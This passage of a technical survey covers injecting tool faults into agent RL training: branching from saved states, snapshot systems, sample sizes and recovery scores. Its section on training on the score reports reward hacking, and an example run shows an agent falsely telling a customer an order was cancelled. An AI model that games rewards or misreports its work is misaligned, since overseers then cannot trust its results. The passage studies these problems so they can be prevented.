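As with the value model, the trainer can describe the fault to the predictor but not to the agent that does the task. Results from Ge and colleagues suggest that such private information can help. On SWE-bench Verified, their language model's grades had an AUC of 0.786 when it was given only the problem statement, and 0.845 when it was also given the code, the tests and the correct solution. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the extra material raised AUC only from 0.789 to 0.799. For a fault, the equivalent information would be which call fails, how many times, and whether another tool could do the job.

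Describing a fault can also make it look easier than it is, because the description reveals the error. If an order lookup returns a price 40% too high, anyone who knows the price is wrong can handle it easily. The agent doesn't know, and in Kraishan's trials agents often missed plausible wrong values. The predictor has to estimate whether the agent would notice the error, but with a careless prompt it may instead estimate how hard the error would be to correct.

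Neither Krsteski and Meyer nor Ge and colleagues injected faults, so their results concern differences between tasks. A predictor could do well across the shop's 23,000 pairs by learning which of the 115 tasks are hard and ignoring the faults. The benchmark-average guess had a similar weakness, since it had a rank correlation of 0.519 with raw difficulty but couldn't order any two tasks within a benchmark. A trainer can check for this problem by taking pairs of faults already run on the same task and counting how often the predictor picks the harder one. A predictor that ignores the faults will do no better than chance.

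## Branching from saved states to isolate a fault's effect

If a tool fails 30 turns into a 40-turn run, the first 30 turns are the same with or without the fault. A trainer who compares whole rollouts reruns those turns every time. People who favour branching, the fifth view, would run the opening once, save the state just before the fault, and run only continuations, which are partial runs from that state to the end. They argue that this takes less compute and gives a cleaner comparison, because the continuations with and without the fault start from the same state.

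### One state, two arms

To measure what a timeout of the cancellation tool does to the shop agent, the trainer takes four steps:

1. The agent works with intact tools until it calls the cancellation tool. Before the tool runs, the trainer saves the database, any running programs, the agent's conversation and the conversation of the model that plays the customer.
2. The trainer restores this state several times, lets the call go through, and runs each copy to the final check. These copies are the control arm.
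3. The trainer restores the state the same number of times, returns a timeout instead, and runs each copy to the end.
4. The pass rate in the control arm minus the pass rate in the fault arm is the fault effect in that state.

With ten whole rollouts per arm, the comparison takes 20 × 40 = 800 turns. Branching takes 30 turns to reach the saved state and 20 × 10 = 200 turns for the continuations, for a total of 230. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that K continuations of a shared opening save K − 1 repetitions of it. Here, that saves 19 × 30 = 570 turns.

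Branching saves a smaller share of the money than of the turns, because the model has more conversation to reread in late turns. If the conversation grows evenly, the last ten of 40 turns account for 43% of the reading, so branching saves 54% of the reading, compared with 71% of the turns. Branching also saves little when the fault comes early. For a fault after five turns, it takes 705 turns instead of 800.

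Branching also ensures that every continuation in the fault arm meets the fault, whereas about a quarter of the runs in Kraishan's whole rollouts never made the call that would have triggered it. Several faults can share a saved state. For example, all nine failure types of *Bench2Robust* could be tested on the same cancellation call. Ten continuations for each, plus ten for one control arm, take 1,030 turns, compared with 4,000 for whole rollouts. The trainer could rank the nine without a control arm, since comparing each with the same control result would not change their order.

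### How many states, and how many continuations from each

The 230 turns give an answer about one situation only. In another run, the shop agent might have reached the cancellation call with different information, and the timeout might have done more harm or less. The error in the estimate therefore has two parts, one from the choice of states and one from chance within each state. If the trainer saves m states and runs n pairs of continuations from each (one with the fault and one without), then

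variance of the estimate = σ_b² / m + σ_w² / (m × n)

Here σ_b² is the between-state variance, which measures how much the true fault effect varies across states. The within-state variance, σ_w², measures how much the difference between a pair's two results varies by chance when the state is fixed. If the pass rates in a state are p₀ without the fault and p₁ with it, that variance is p₀(1−p₀) + p₁(1−p₁), and σ_w² is its average over states.

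The cost is m × (C_p + n × C_c), where C_p is the cost of reaching a state and C_c is the cost of one pair of continuations. Multiplying variance by cost removes m:

(σ_b² + σ_w² / n) × (C_p + n × C_c)

A lower value means more precision for the same money. When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on n: n × σ_b² × C_c, which grows with n, and σ_w² × C_p / n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of pairs per state is

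n = √( C_p σ_w² / (C_c σ_b²) )

It is better to run more pairs per state when openings are long and results are noisy, and to sample more states when continuations are expensive and the states are varied. Survey statisticians use the same rule to decide how many households to interview in each village.

Suppose the shop agent passes 80% of the time without the timeout. With it, the agent passes 60% of the time if it has already looked up the order's status, which it does in half of all runs, and 20% if it hasn't. The fault effect is then 20 points in half of the states and 60 in the others, so σ_b² is 0.04. The within-state variances are 0.40 and 0.32, so σ_w² is 0.36. Reaching a state takes 30 turns and a pair of continuations takes 20. The formula gives √(30 × 0.36 / (20 × 0.04)) = 3.7, or about four pairs per state. For roughly 800 turns, the options compare like this:

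| Plan | Turns | Standard error of the fault effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten whole rollouts per arm | 800 | 20 points |
| One state, 38 pairs | 790 | 22 points |
| Seven states, four pairs each | 770 | 14 points |
| Sixteen states, one pair each | 800 | 16 points |

Branching from only one state is worse than not branching. However many continuations the trainer adds, the standard error stays above 20 points, because the effect varies that much between states. Branching from seven states is clearly better, and whole rollouts would need about 1,720 turns to match it. It therefore saves about 55% of the turns, rather than the 71% that the turn count for a single state suggests.

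A trainer won't know the two variances in advance, but n doesn't have to be exact. In this example, any n from two to eight pairs per state needs at most 13% more compute than the best n to reach the same precision. If the same fault came after only five turns, the formula would give 0.8, which rounds to one pair per state, and branching would hardly differ from running whole rollouts.

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same trade-off in training. They branch at random points, where a new branch requires half a rollout on average, and get about 1.5 times as many samples from the same budget. They warn that starting fewer separate runs and branching more from each narrows what the agent explores.

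### Why the control arm needs fresh runs

A trainer needs a control arm even though the original run already shows what happened without the fault. Two experiments on repairing failed runs show why, although they remove a mistake where a trainer would add a fault.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulated the back office of an online shop with 15 basic tools and collected 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. A second model read each failed run and proposed one replacement action at a step of its choice. The program rebuilt the state before that step by repeating the recorded actions and checked that every tool response matched the original byte for byte. The same agent then continued five times from the replacement action and five times from its original action. Canale and Soulis call the second set a placebo.

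The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo. When the program restarted runs at random steps without repairing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. But when it restarted the same runs from their first irreversible action, such as a refund, only 3.5% succeeded. The control arm therefore has to start at the same step as the arm it is compared with.

With five continuations per arm and both pass rates near 50%, the estimated difference for a single run has a standard error of 32 points. Even averaged over 62 runs, the best model's score had a 95% interval from 40 to 63 points. Canale and Soulis had also dropped 40 of 143 candidate runs because the results changed too often on restarting. A trainer who wants faults with pass rates near 50% is looking for such unstable cases and would need more continuations for each. The agents were small models in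 one simulated environment, so the size of the effects may not carry over to other models or environments.

Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, ran a similar test on teams of language-model agents. They took 50 successful and 50 failed runs from each of seven combinations of team and benchmark, found local mistakes in them, and restarted each run at the mistake. One arm kept the original step and the other replaced it with a correction. Four of the seven show how much the control arm matters:

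| Team and benchmark | Failed runs rescued, no repair | Failed runs rescued, with repair | Successful runs that succeeded again, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 1.0% | 47.2% | 98.0% |
| MathChat, school maths | 42.1% | 49.4% | 89.3% |
| Magentic-One, assistant tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% | 36.7% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% | 40.2% |

With repair, the MathChat and MetaGPT teams rescued almost the same share of failed runs. But MathChat rescued 42.1% without repair, so repair added only 7.3 percentage points, which could be chance. Repair added 46.2 points for MetaGPT.

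The last column matters more for injected faults. Magentic-One repeated only 36.7% of its successes when nothing had changed. Some of those runs had probably succeeded by luck, and some of the replays may have differed from the original. A trainer who injected a harmless fault into these runs and compared the results with the original successes would attribute a 63-point drop in the success rate to the fault.

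An accurate estimate of a fault's effect isn't enough to decide whether to train on it. A fault the agent can't get past has the largest effect possible for its task, but its groups are all uniform because every run fails. The trainer also needs the fault arm's pass rate, which the same continuations provide.

### Branching during training

Continuations can serve as training data as well as measurements. TRACE already restarts finished rollouts partway to produce more mixed groups. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, go further and use the comparison itself as the training signal for an agent that fixes software bugs. In each rollout, they pick up to four steps where the agent was uncertain, favouring edits over reading. They restore the state before each step, have the agent take a different action, and run the branch to the end. The advantage of the original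 action is then

A = result of the original rollout − result of the branch

which is 1, 0 or −1. All other steps keep the usual comparison with the group's average.

A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Plain GRPO reached 36.7% in the same 40 hours on the same eight GPUs, although it completed more rollouts (37,824 compared with 24,000). In a shorter test, Li and colleagues instead replaced a rollout with a branch whenever the branch did better. That version scored 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for the step-by-step comparison and 33.3% for plain GRPO. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing actions, and less from finding extra successes.

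They also tested how to divide four branches per rollout. One branch at each of four steps gave 36.2%, two at each of two steps gave 35.8%, and four at a single step gave 35.0%. The differences are small and come from one training run each, but the order fits the formula. Training needed the original rollouts anyway, so reaching a state took almost no extra compute. This puts C_p near zero, where the best plan is one branch per state. A trainer who saves states from ordinary training rollouts could also score faults with C_p near zero.

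The branches in this experiment tested the agent's own alternative actions, with no injected faults. Each comparison was very noisy, and training could use the comparisons only because the noise averaged out over up to 96,000 branches. A score for a single fault has far fewer continuations to average over.

*Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) branches from the moment after an error. When the agent makes a wrong tool call during training, a second model writes a realistic error message. The agent then makes several attempts to recover, each starting from the conversation, the failed call and the message. These attempts form one GRPO group. Since they share the same starting point, any difference in reward comes from what the agent did next. The attempts also tend to vary more than full rollouts on hard tasks, which helps to avoid uniform groups.

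Fission-GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a multi-turn function-calling benchmark from 42.75% to 46.75%, and the share of errors the model recovered from rose by 5.7 points. The errors were the agent's own, but a trainer could build the same groups from injected ones. Fission-GRPO has no comparison runs without the error, so it can't measure how much harm an error does. It also restores only text, which is enough because the reward compares each tool call with a known correct call. In a long run with a changing database, the trainer would have to restore the database too.

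### Copying a running environment

Saving the state of a simple simulator is easy. The world in *ReplayRCA* is a single data structure, and a program can rebuild any moment in a run by repeating the recorded actions. Saving is harder when an agent edits code or operates a desktop, because the state then includes files, installed packages and running programs. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains why a snapshot has to include both the files and the memory of running programs. If the trainer restores only the files, a running program still has file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, while restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have changed since the snapshot.

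The overhead of branching can outweigh what it saves. In the software experiment by Li and colleagues, setting up the branches for 64 rollouts took 36.2 seconds, while running them took 28.1 seconds. When the team artificially doubled the overhead of saving, restoring and replaying, the method's lead over GRPO fell from 2.8 to 1.4 points, and at four times the overhead the lead disappeared.

DeltaBox cuts this cost by saving only what has changed since the last snapshot. In the tree searches that Dong and colleagues measured, a typical step changed 12.2% of the program memory and about 0.005% of the files. They compared it with three other methods on software bugs:

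| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, restart the agent and repeat its earlier actions | not given | 14.2 seconds |
| E2B (virtual machine) | 1,072 milliseconds | 425 milliseconds |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | 840 milliseconds | 644 milliseconds |
| DeltaBox | 11 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |

The agent doesn't wait for the 11-millisecond save, because DeltaBox does it while the language model writes its next message. DeltaBox can also start up to 64 copies of one saved state, in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each.

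Screening faults hardly requires restores this fast. The 570 turns saved in the example would take 48 minutes at the telephone-support agent's pace of about five seconds per model call, while twenty restores by the slowest method in the table take less than five minutes. Millisecond restores matter more when a program branches at nearly every step, as in tree search, or when the continuations are short.

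Memory may be the tighter limit. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a desktop environment that needs 4 gigabytes, so 20 separate copies would need 80. The system copies a whole running workspace, including the browser and the display, and lets the copies share all memory that none of them has changed. This reduced peak memory by up to 43%. The copying, together with reusing earlier tool results and running likely tool calls in advance, also shortened rollouts by 23%.

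Both systems change the operating system's kernel, which many shared computing clusters don't allow. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running a substitute kernel as an ordinary program without administrator rights. In tests on chip-design software, which holds large amounts of data in memory, copying a live session took 1.03 seconds instead of 86.5, and sessions running side by side used 31% to 72% less memory.

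### What a snapshot leaves out

Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo what the shop agent has done outside the saved environment, such as sending a real email or charging a real card. *BunshinRL* acknowledges this limit for external services in general. The usual remedy is to replace live services with recordings. Li and colleagues froze the packages their agent could install, recorded the web requests made by the correct solution, and played the responses back during training. Recordings work less well for faults, because a fault makes the agent send requests that the recorded run never made, such as retrying a call or trying another service, and these have no recorded response. A simulated service is safer because it can answer new requests.

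Some tasks also give different results when nothing has changed. Li and colleagues ran each task's correct solution three times and dropped the tasks whose test results differed, which removed 6.8% of the tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another. A little remaining noise did limited harm. When they replaced the output of 10% of the replayed steps with output from another run, the score fell from 36.2% to 34.8%, still above plain GRPO's 33.4%.

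Hidden randomness is harder to notice. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states in a benchmark where tools fail at random. The restored states matched the originals exactly, and a fixed script replaced the agent, so any difference had to come from the environment. The restored run still diverged from the original in nine of the 24 states with a 5% failure rate, and in 20 with a 20% rate. The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the snapshots included that position, every restored run matched.

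This omission is especially likely in fault injection, because wrappers like the one in *ReliabilityBench* draw a random number at every call. It is also easy to miss, because five copies of each state always agreed, having started from the same wrong position in the random number sequence, and the final grade never changed. If the shop agent's continuations all started from the same position, they would meet the same later faults, and ten of them would give less information than ten independent continuations.

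Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and the original run, and found no earlier work on agent failures that reported one. A trainer needs exact agreement to compare single runs step by step, but if only pass rates matter, restored runs just need to succeed as often as uninterrupted ones. A scripted test like theirs needs no model calls and would reveal hidden randomness before any expensive runs begin. Comparing pass rates takes more work. With 100 restored and 100 uninterrupted runs at a pass rate near 50%, the difference has a standard error of seven points, so a small bias could go unnoticed. But the trainer could make this check once for each environment instead of once for each fault.

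Branching also assumes that the run was normal until the fault occurred. A tool that times out in deployment has often timed out earlier in the same run, and the agent may already have become more careful or switched to another tool. A state saved from a clean run leaves out that experience. To measure the effect of a tool that is unreliable throughout, the trainer has to let it fail from the start, so the runs with and without the fault have few early steps in common that could be saved and reused.

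## Scoring the recovery itself instead of final success

When a tool fails partway through a run, the final result depends on how the agent responds and on everything it does afterwards. Supporters of a sixth view would score only the response. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about testing, because a final pass or fail doesn't show when a run became unrecoverable or whether the agent missed a chance to save it.

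Four runs of the shop agent illustrate the difference. In each of them, the cancellation tool times out once without cancelling the order.

| Run | What the agent does next | Order after the response | Extra turns | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks up the order, finds it open and tries again | Cancelled | 2 | Pass |
| B | Does the same, but later enters a wrong address for the other order | Cancelled | 2 | Fail |
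| C | Tells the customer that the tool is down and stops | Open | 0 | Fail |
| D | Tells the customer that the order is cancelled | Open | 0 | Fail |

Runs B, C and D all score zero on the final check, although B handled the timeout exactly as well as A. A recovery score would rank A and B equal, and would probably put C above D, because in C the agent at least noticed the problem.

### What a recovery score can contain

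A recovery score can cover whether the agent noticed the fault, whether it chose correctly among retrying, switching tools and stopping, whether it restored the correct state, and how many turns it lost.

Whether an agent noticed a problem has to be inferred from what it writes. Kraishan had a language model judge this from one tool call, the result and the agent's next message, without telling it whether the trial contained a fault. Its yes-or-no verdicts matched a human's in 85.9% of 92 trials. An agent that notices a problem but doesn't mention it counts as having missed it.

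To assess the agent's choice, Kraishan recorded whether its first action after the fault differed from the one that failed. This is easy to compute but is a poor measure of quality, because repeating the same call is often the right response to a brief timeout. The right choice depends on what the failed call actually did. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on business workflows in which a change, such as a payment, went through but the confirmation was lost. Simply resending failed calls duplicated the change in 53.33% of trials, whereas retrying produced no duplicates when the failure came before the change. The agent may see the same timeout in both cases, but the trainer knows which case it is because it injected the fault.

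The correct state is easy to define for the timeout, since the order should be cancelled exactly once. Sah and colleagues check the log of changes as well as the final state, because checking only the agent's answer can miss a duplicate charge. A recovery score may therefore catch harm that the final check misses.

*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) measures lost turns by counting the steps from when the agent first leaves the required path to when it returns. It excludes tasks in which the agent never left the path, instead of giving them full marks. A trainer should likewise exclude runs in which the fault never fired.

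These measures can rank the same faults differently, as Kraishan's results show:

| Fault | Agent noticed | End state matched a clean run | Three or more calls in a row to the same tool | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | not defined | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
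| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

Wrong values look worst when measured by whether the agent notices the problem, missing tools when measured by the end state, and renamed parameters when measured by extra steps. If a trainer combined these measures into one score, the weights would largely determine which fault ranked first. It seems safer to give most of the weight to the restored state and use the other measures to explain failures. For example, reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often than their ordinary counterparts and noticed problems 9.3 points less often, but recovery did not clearly differ.

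A low recovery rate may also mean that the agent can't do the task. Sah and colleagues therefore ran every trial twice, with and without the fault. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.54% of clean runs and 39.03% of faulty ones. They recovered in 46.72% of the trials whose clean run succeeded. This measure excludes tasks the agent can't do, but it still counts a trial as recovered only if the whole workflow succeeds. Kraishan's comparison of end states has the same limitation. A score for recovery alone would check the state as soon as the agent had dealt with the fault.

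### Why recovery takes fewer runs to measure

Suppose the shop agent recovers from a fault in 50% of runs, completes the task in 40% of those runs, and never completes it without recovering. Its final pass rate is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Training that raises the recovery rate to 60% raises the final pass rate only to 24%.

To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, a trainer needs about this many rollouts before training and the same number after it:

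n = 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance). The trainer needs about 380 rollouts per arm to see the improvement in recovery and about 1,680 to see it in final success. The gap depends on how often the agent finishes after recovering:

| Runs finished after recovery | Final pass rate before and after | Rollouts per arm, final success | Rollouts per arm, recovery |
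|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% and 54% | 480 | 380 |
| 40% | 20% and 24% | 1,680 | 380 |
| 10% | 5% and 6% | 8,160 | 380 |

If r is the recovery rate and q is the share of recovered runs that the agent finishes, the ratio between the two sample sizes is roughly

(1 − rq) / (q(1 − r))

When q is close to 1, the ratio is also close to 1 and a recovery score saves little. This would typically happen when the fault comes near the end of an easy task. The score saves a lot when the fault comes early or the rest of the task is hard.

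A trainer who branches from saved states can save even more turns by ending each continuation once the agent has finished responding to the fault. If ten turns remain after a timeout but the agent deals with it in four, 380 continuations take 1,520 turns. Measuring final success would take 16,800 turns.

Errors in the score reduce this advantage. Suppose a language-model judge mislabels 14% of successful recoveries and 14% of failed ones, which is roughly how often the judge disagreed with the human in Kraishan's check. A true rise from 50% to 60% then appears as a rise from 50% to 57%, and the trainer needs about 750 rollouts per arm to detect it instead of 380. A program that reads the database avoids this problem.

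The calculation also assumes that training leaves q unchanged. If the agent learned to recover more often by checking everything several times, it might run out of turns later. If recovery rose to 60% but q fell to 33%, final success would still be about 20%.

### Partial credit in long tasks

Dense scores give credit for partial success. Most evidence on them concerns progress through a task, not recovery from an injected fault, but it does show how much information a pass-or-fail score discards. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li et al.) divides each command-line project into subtasks, scores each from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted average. Of 782 runs, 6.4% reached the pass mark of 0.95 and 30.8% scored below 0.05. The remaining 62.8% made some progress that a pass-or-fail check would have recorded as zero. Runs that scored between 0.75 and 0.95 were almost twice as common as passes.

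Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, use such scores for training. Their 1,170 tasks resemble fault injection, although the damage is there from the start. A program builds a correct set of files, such as a shop's sales records, and then corrupts it with duplicate rows, missing records or altered formats. Because the program knows the correct result of every step, it can grade the agent's files after each turn:

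progress = sum over steps of (weight of the step × lowest score among that step and the steps it depends on)

The weights add up to 1. Taking the lowest score gives no credit for correct sales totals if the agent calculated them from a wrong table. The reward for a run is 1 for passing the final check, plus 0.25 times the progress at the end.

The main reason to score recovery is to get a signal from groups in which every rollout fails. *Bench2Robust* found that 38% of tasks had no reward variance without partial credit. Hu and colleagues ran 24 groups of eight rollouts on versions of one data-repair task, half with an untrained model and half with a trained one. None of the 192 rollouts passed, but progress varied within every group. In one rollout, the agent completed all the work but never submitted it, so it received full progress but did not pass.

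They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model with and without the progress reward and tested it on 18 long computing and maths tasks, five times each. Its average score was 0.29 with the progress reward and 0.25 without it, the same as before training. With the reward, 7% of runs fully solved a task and two tasks were solved at least once, compared with 6% and one task without it. This is very weak evidence that the reward helps the model fully solve more tasks. The reduction in compute is clearer. Each training step took 9.0 GPU-hours with the reward instead of 16.7, probably because the trainer had fewer uniform groups to discard and replace.

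*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* compares four rewards on travel planning, where a plan must satisfy common-sense rules and the customer's requirements. The densest reward gives credit for each rule satisfied, the middle one for each set of rules satisfied in full, and the sparsest only for a fully correct plan. The fourth is staged, moving from the densest to the sparsest during training.

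| Share of fully correct plans | Densest | Middle | Sparsest | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

The paper concludes that outcome-only feedback is insufficient because the sparsest reward never scored highest. But it trailed the best reward by only 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points, and with 1,000 test tasks, such differences have a standard error of about two points. The results are clearer on questions outside travel planning, where the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% before reinforcement learning, 36.7% after training with the densest reward and 42.9% after training with the middle one. Very dense rewards can apparently make an agent too specialized in one kind of task.

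Pu and colleagues make the strongest case against dense rewards. Their method, CANOPY, rewards only the final result. They argue that partial credit compensates for groups that are too small and can reward progress in the wrong direction. When they rewarded the share of tests passed instead, the score on AppWorld fell from 79.5% to 77.7%. They call this difference suggestive because they trained each version only once. Cutting the group size from 32 to 8 lowered the score by 16.4 points, though it also removed three quarters of the training rollouts.

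The two positions are compatible if success is much rarer in one setting than in the other. The model used by Pu and colleagues already passed 22.8% of ordinary test tasks before training, and groups with no successes disappeared within about ten steps. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues tested solved only 3.2% of their tasks. At that rate, even a group of 32 attempts has no successes 35% of the time. Larger groups are probably enough if the agent sometimes gets past the fault and finishes, but if it almost never finishes, partial credit may be the only practical signal.

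### Training on the score

When a recovery score is part of the reward, the agent learns whatever raises the score, including behaviour that repairs nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a coding agent that earned points for editing files, running tests and producing a set of changes. The points eliminated groups in which every reward was zero, so training had a signal. The agent then made more edits and ran more tests without fixing the bugs.

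Making the bonus small doesn't help under GRPO. If every rollout in a group fails, the rewards differ only by the bonus λs, where s is the recovery score and λ is its weight. The advantage is then

(λs_i − λ × mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s_i − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

and λ cancels out. If four of eight failed rollouts earn a bonus of 0.01 for looking up the order, they get advantages of +1 and the others get −1, exactly as if four of the eight had passed.

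*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports experiments in which agents received a small bonus for improving their predictions of what the environment would show next. All eleven runs that kept this bonus with GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly while completing almost no tasks. Changing the size of the bonus tenfold made no difference. Removing the division by the standard deviation from the normalisation prevented the collapse, but the agents still did no better than those trained without the bonus. A recovery score needn't fail in the same way, because repairing a fault is closer to success than predicting the environment is. But the normalisation cancels the size of any bonus, including one for recovery.

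An agent rewarded for recovery may also break something to get credit for repairing it. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) prevents this in visual tasks by rewarding only the net change in progress, so the penalty for losing a completed subgoal equals the reward for regaining it. The task completion rate with this method was 3.2 percentage points higher than with a version that rewarded completed subgoals again at every step.

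Hu and colleagues also try 14 ways of gaming the progress score before admitting a task, and require all of them to earn zero. They keep the code for the progress score separate from the code for the final check, so that a bug in one doesn't carry over to the other. Even without gaming, the score can rank the wrong agent higher. With their reward, an agent that passes 5% of runs and nearly completes the rest could outscore one that passes 23% and makes no progress on the rest.

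### Using the score only to choose faults

A trainer can avoid these risks by choosing faults with the recovery score and training on the final result. Training then never rewards the agent for a high recovery score, so it doesn't encourage the agent to game it. A bad score can still waste rollouts on the wrong faults, but the trainer can correct that when next selecting faults.

The main danger is choosing faults that provide no training signal. If the agent recovers half the time but finishes only 2% of the runs in which it recovers, the fault gets an ideal recovery score. But the final pass rate is 1%, so in nearly all groups of eight, every run would fail. The trainer could put the same fault into an easier task, where recovery leads to a pass more often, or add recovery to the reward and accept the risks of training on it.

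A recovery score can also favor faults whose repair doesn't matter. Suppose the order lookup returns a price 40% too high, but the customer only wants to cancel. The agent may notice the wrong price about half the time, which makes the fault look informative even though the price doesn't affect the cancellation. Kraishan's wrong values likewise had little effect on the final state. Such faults can still do harm, because an agent can leave the database correct and still tell the customer the wrong price. Whether the repair matters depends partly on whether the final check covers what the agent says.

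### Checking that recovery leads to success

A trainer can test a recovery score by comparing the final pass rates of runs with and without recovery. If the rates are q₁ and q₀, and the agent recovers with probability r, then

final pass rate = r × q₁ + (1−r) × q₀

Raising r by ten percentage points raises the final pass rate by a tenth of q₁ − q₀. If q₁ and q₀ are about equal, the score measures something that barely affects the result.

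Measuring how noticing a fault relates to recovery requires comparing trials with the same fault type and the same agent. When Kraishan pooled all the faults, agents reached the right end state in 55.6% of trials where they noticed the problem and 55.7% of trials where they didn't. Pooling hid a relationship because wrong values were both the hardest faults to notice and among the easiest to recover from. Within the same fault type, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent noticed. After also adjusting for the model, the ratio fell to 1.29, which could be due to chance. Noticing alone is therefore a weak substitute for final success.

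Even within one fault, a good recovery and a good finish may occur in the same runs without one causing the other. Branching can test whether the recovery causes the success. The trainer saves the state after the timeout, has a script complete the cancellation correctly in one set of continuations, and leaves the order open in the other. If the agent passes 40% of the time with the repair and 5% without it, about 20 continuations per set are usually enough to show the difference.

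Recovery steps that look sensible may not help, so a trainer should test whether a step helps before awarding points for it. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared giving agents advice on recovering from tool errors with giving them a neutral reminder. In the three main comparisons, the advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points, though missing results leave the last two inconclusive. Revised guidance did better in a later test on six related tasks, with 161 successes in 192 planned runs against 142.

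To be useful for choosing between faults, the score must also rank them in roughly the same order as final success would. Across the 17 models that Li and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between average partial credit and pass rate was 0.74. That agreement is only moderate, and it is for ranking models, so the ranking of faults for a single agent has to be tested separately. A trainer could run a sample of faults to the end and compare their ranking by score with their ranking by final success.

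The formula for the final pass rate can also help detect problems during training. If q₁ is 40% and q₀ is zero, raising recovery from 50% to 80% should add 12 percentage points to final success. If final success doesn't change, the agent may have learned to raise its recovery score without repairing the fault, or its repairs may be using up the turns it needs to finish.

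## How many runs a usable estimate takes

All six approaches depend on measured pass or recovery rates, even if only to train or check a predictor. A rate is more reliable when it is based on more rollouts, and how many are enough depends on the decision it will inform. Finding faults of roughly the right difficulty takes far fewer rollouts than ranking them exactly.

### The error in a measured pass rate

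If the agent passes s of n rollouts, the measured pass rate is p̂ = s/n. Its standard error, the typical distance between p̂ and the true rate p, is √(p(1−p)/n).

| Rollouts | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.1 | Highest plausible pass rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 53% |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 31% |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 17% |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 9% |
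| 64 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 5% |

Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Running each of the shop agent's 200 faults 64 times would take 12,800 rollouts, or 1.28 billion tokens.

The last column is there because the formula fails when every rollout has the same result. With no successes, p̂ is zero and so is the estimated standard error. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this doesn't prove the true rate is zero. A safer figure is the pass rate at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Eight straight failures are compatible with a pass rate as high as 31%.

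Groups of eight rollouts are common because they work well for training, which needs fewer rollouts than measuring a pass rate does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, at a pass rate of 50%, a group of eight gives 93% of the gradient that a very large group would give. But a pass rate estimated from the same eight rollouts has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

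### Why measured learnability is too low

A trainer usually estimates learnability by putting the measured pass rate into the formula, as p̂(1−p̂). This plug-in estimate is too low on average. The average of p̂² is p² plus the variance of p̂, so

average of p̂(1−p̂) = p − p² − p(1−p)/n = p(1−p) × (1 − 1/n)

With eight rollouts the estimate is on average 12.5% too low, and with four it is 25% too low. Multiplying it by n/(n−1), where n is the number of rollouts, removes the bias. With s successes and f failures, the corrected estimate is s × f / (n(n−1)).

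The bias can change the order of faults only when they get different numbers of rollouts. For example, a fault with a 50% pass rate and four rollouts has an average plug-in score of 0.188, while one with a 30% pass rate and 32 rollouts averages 0.203. The trainer would tend to choose the second fault even though its true learnability is lower (0.21 compared with 0.25).

### What a filter discards by mistake

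A filter that keeps only mixed groups can go wrong at both ends of the range. With eight rollouts, a fault that the agent survives one time in ten produces eight failures with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the trainer discards it as impossible. At the other end, *ThinkPrior* (2026) puts the chance of a mixed group at 33.7% for a pass rate of 95%, so the filter keeps about a third of the faults that the agent has nearly mastered. The two mistakes respond differently to more rollouts:

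| Rollouts | Fault at 5% discarded as impossible | Fault at 10% discarded as impossible | Fault at 95% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 66% | 19% |
| 8 | 66% | 43% | 34% |
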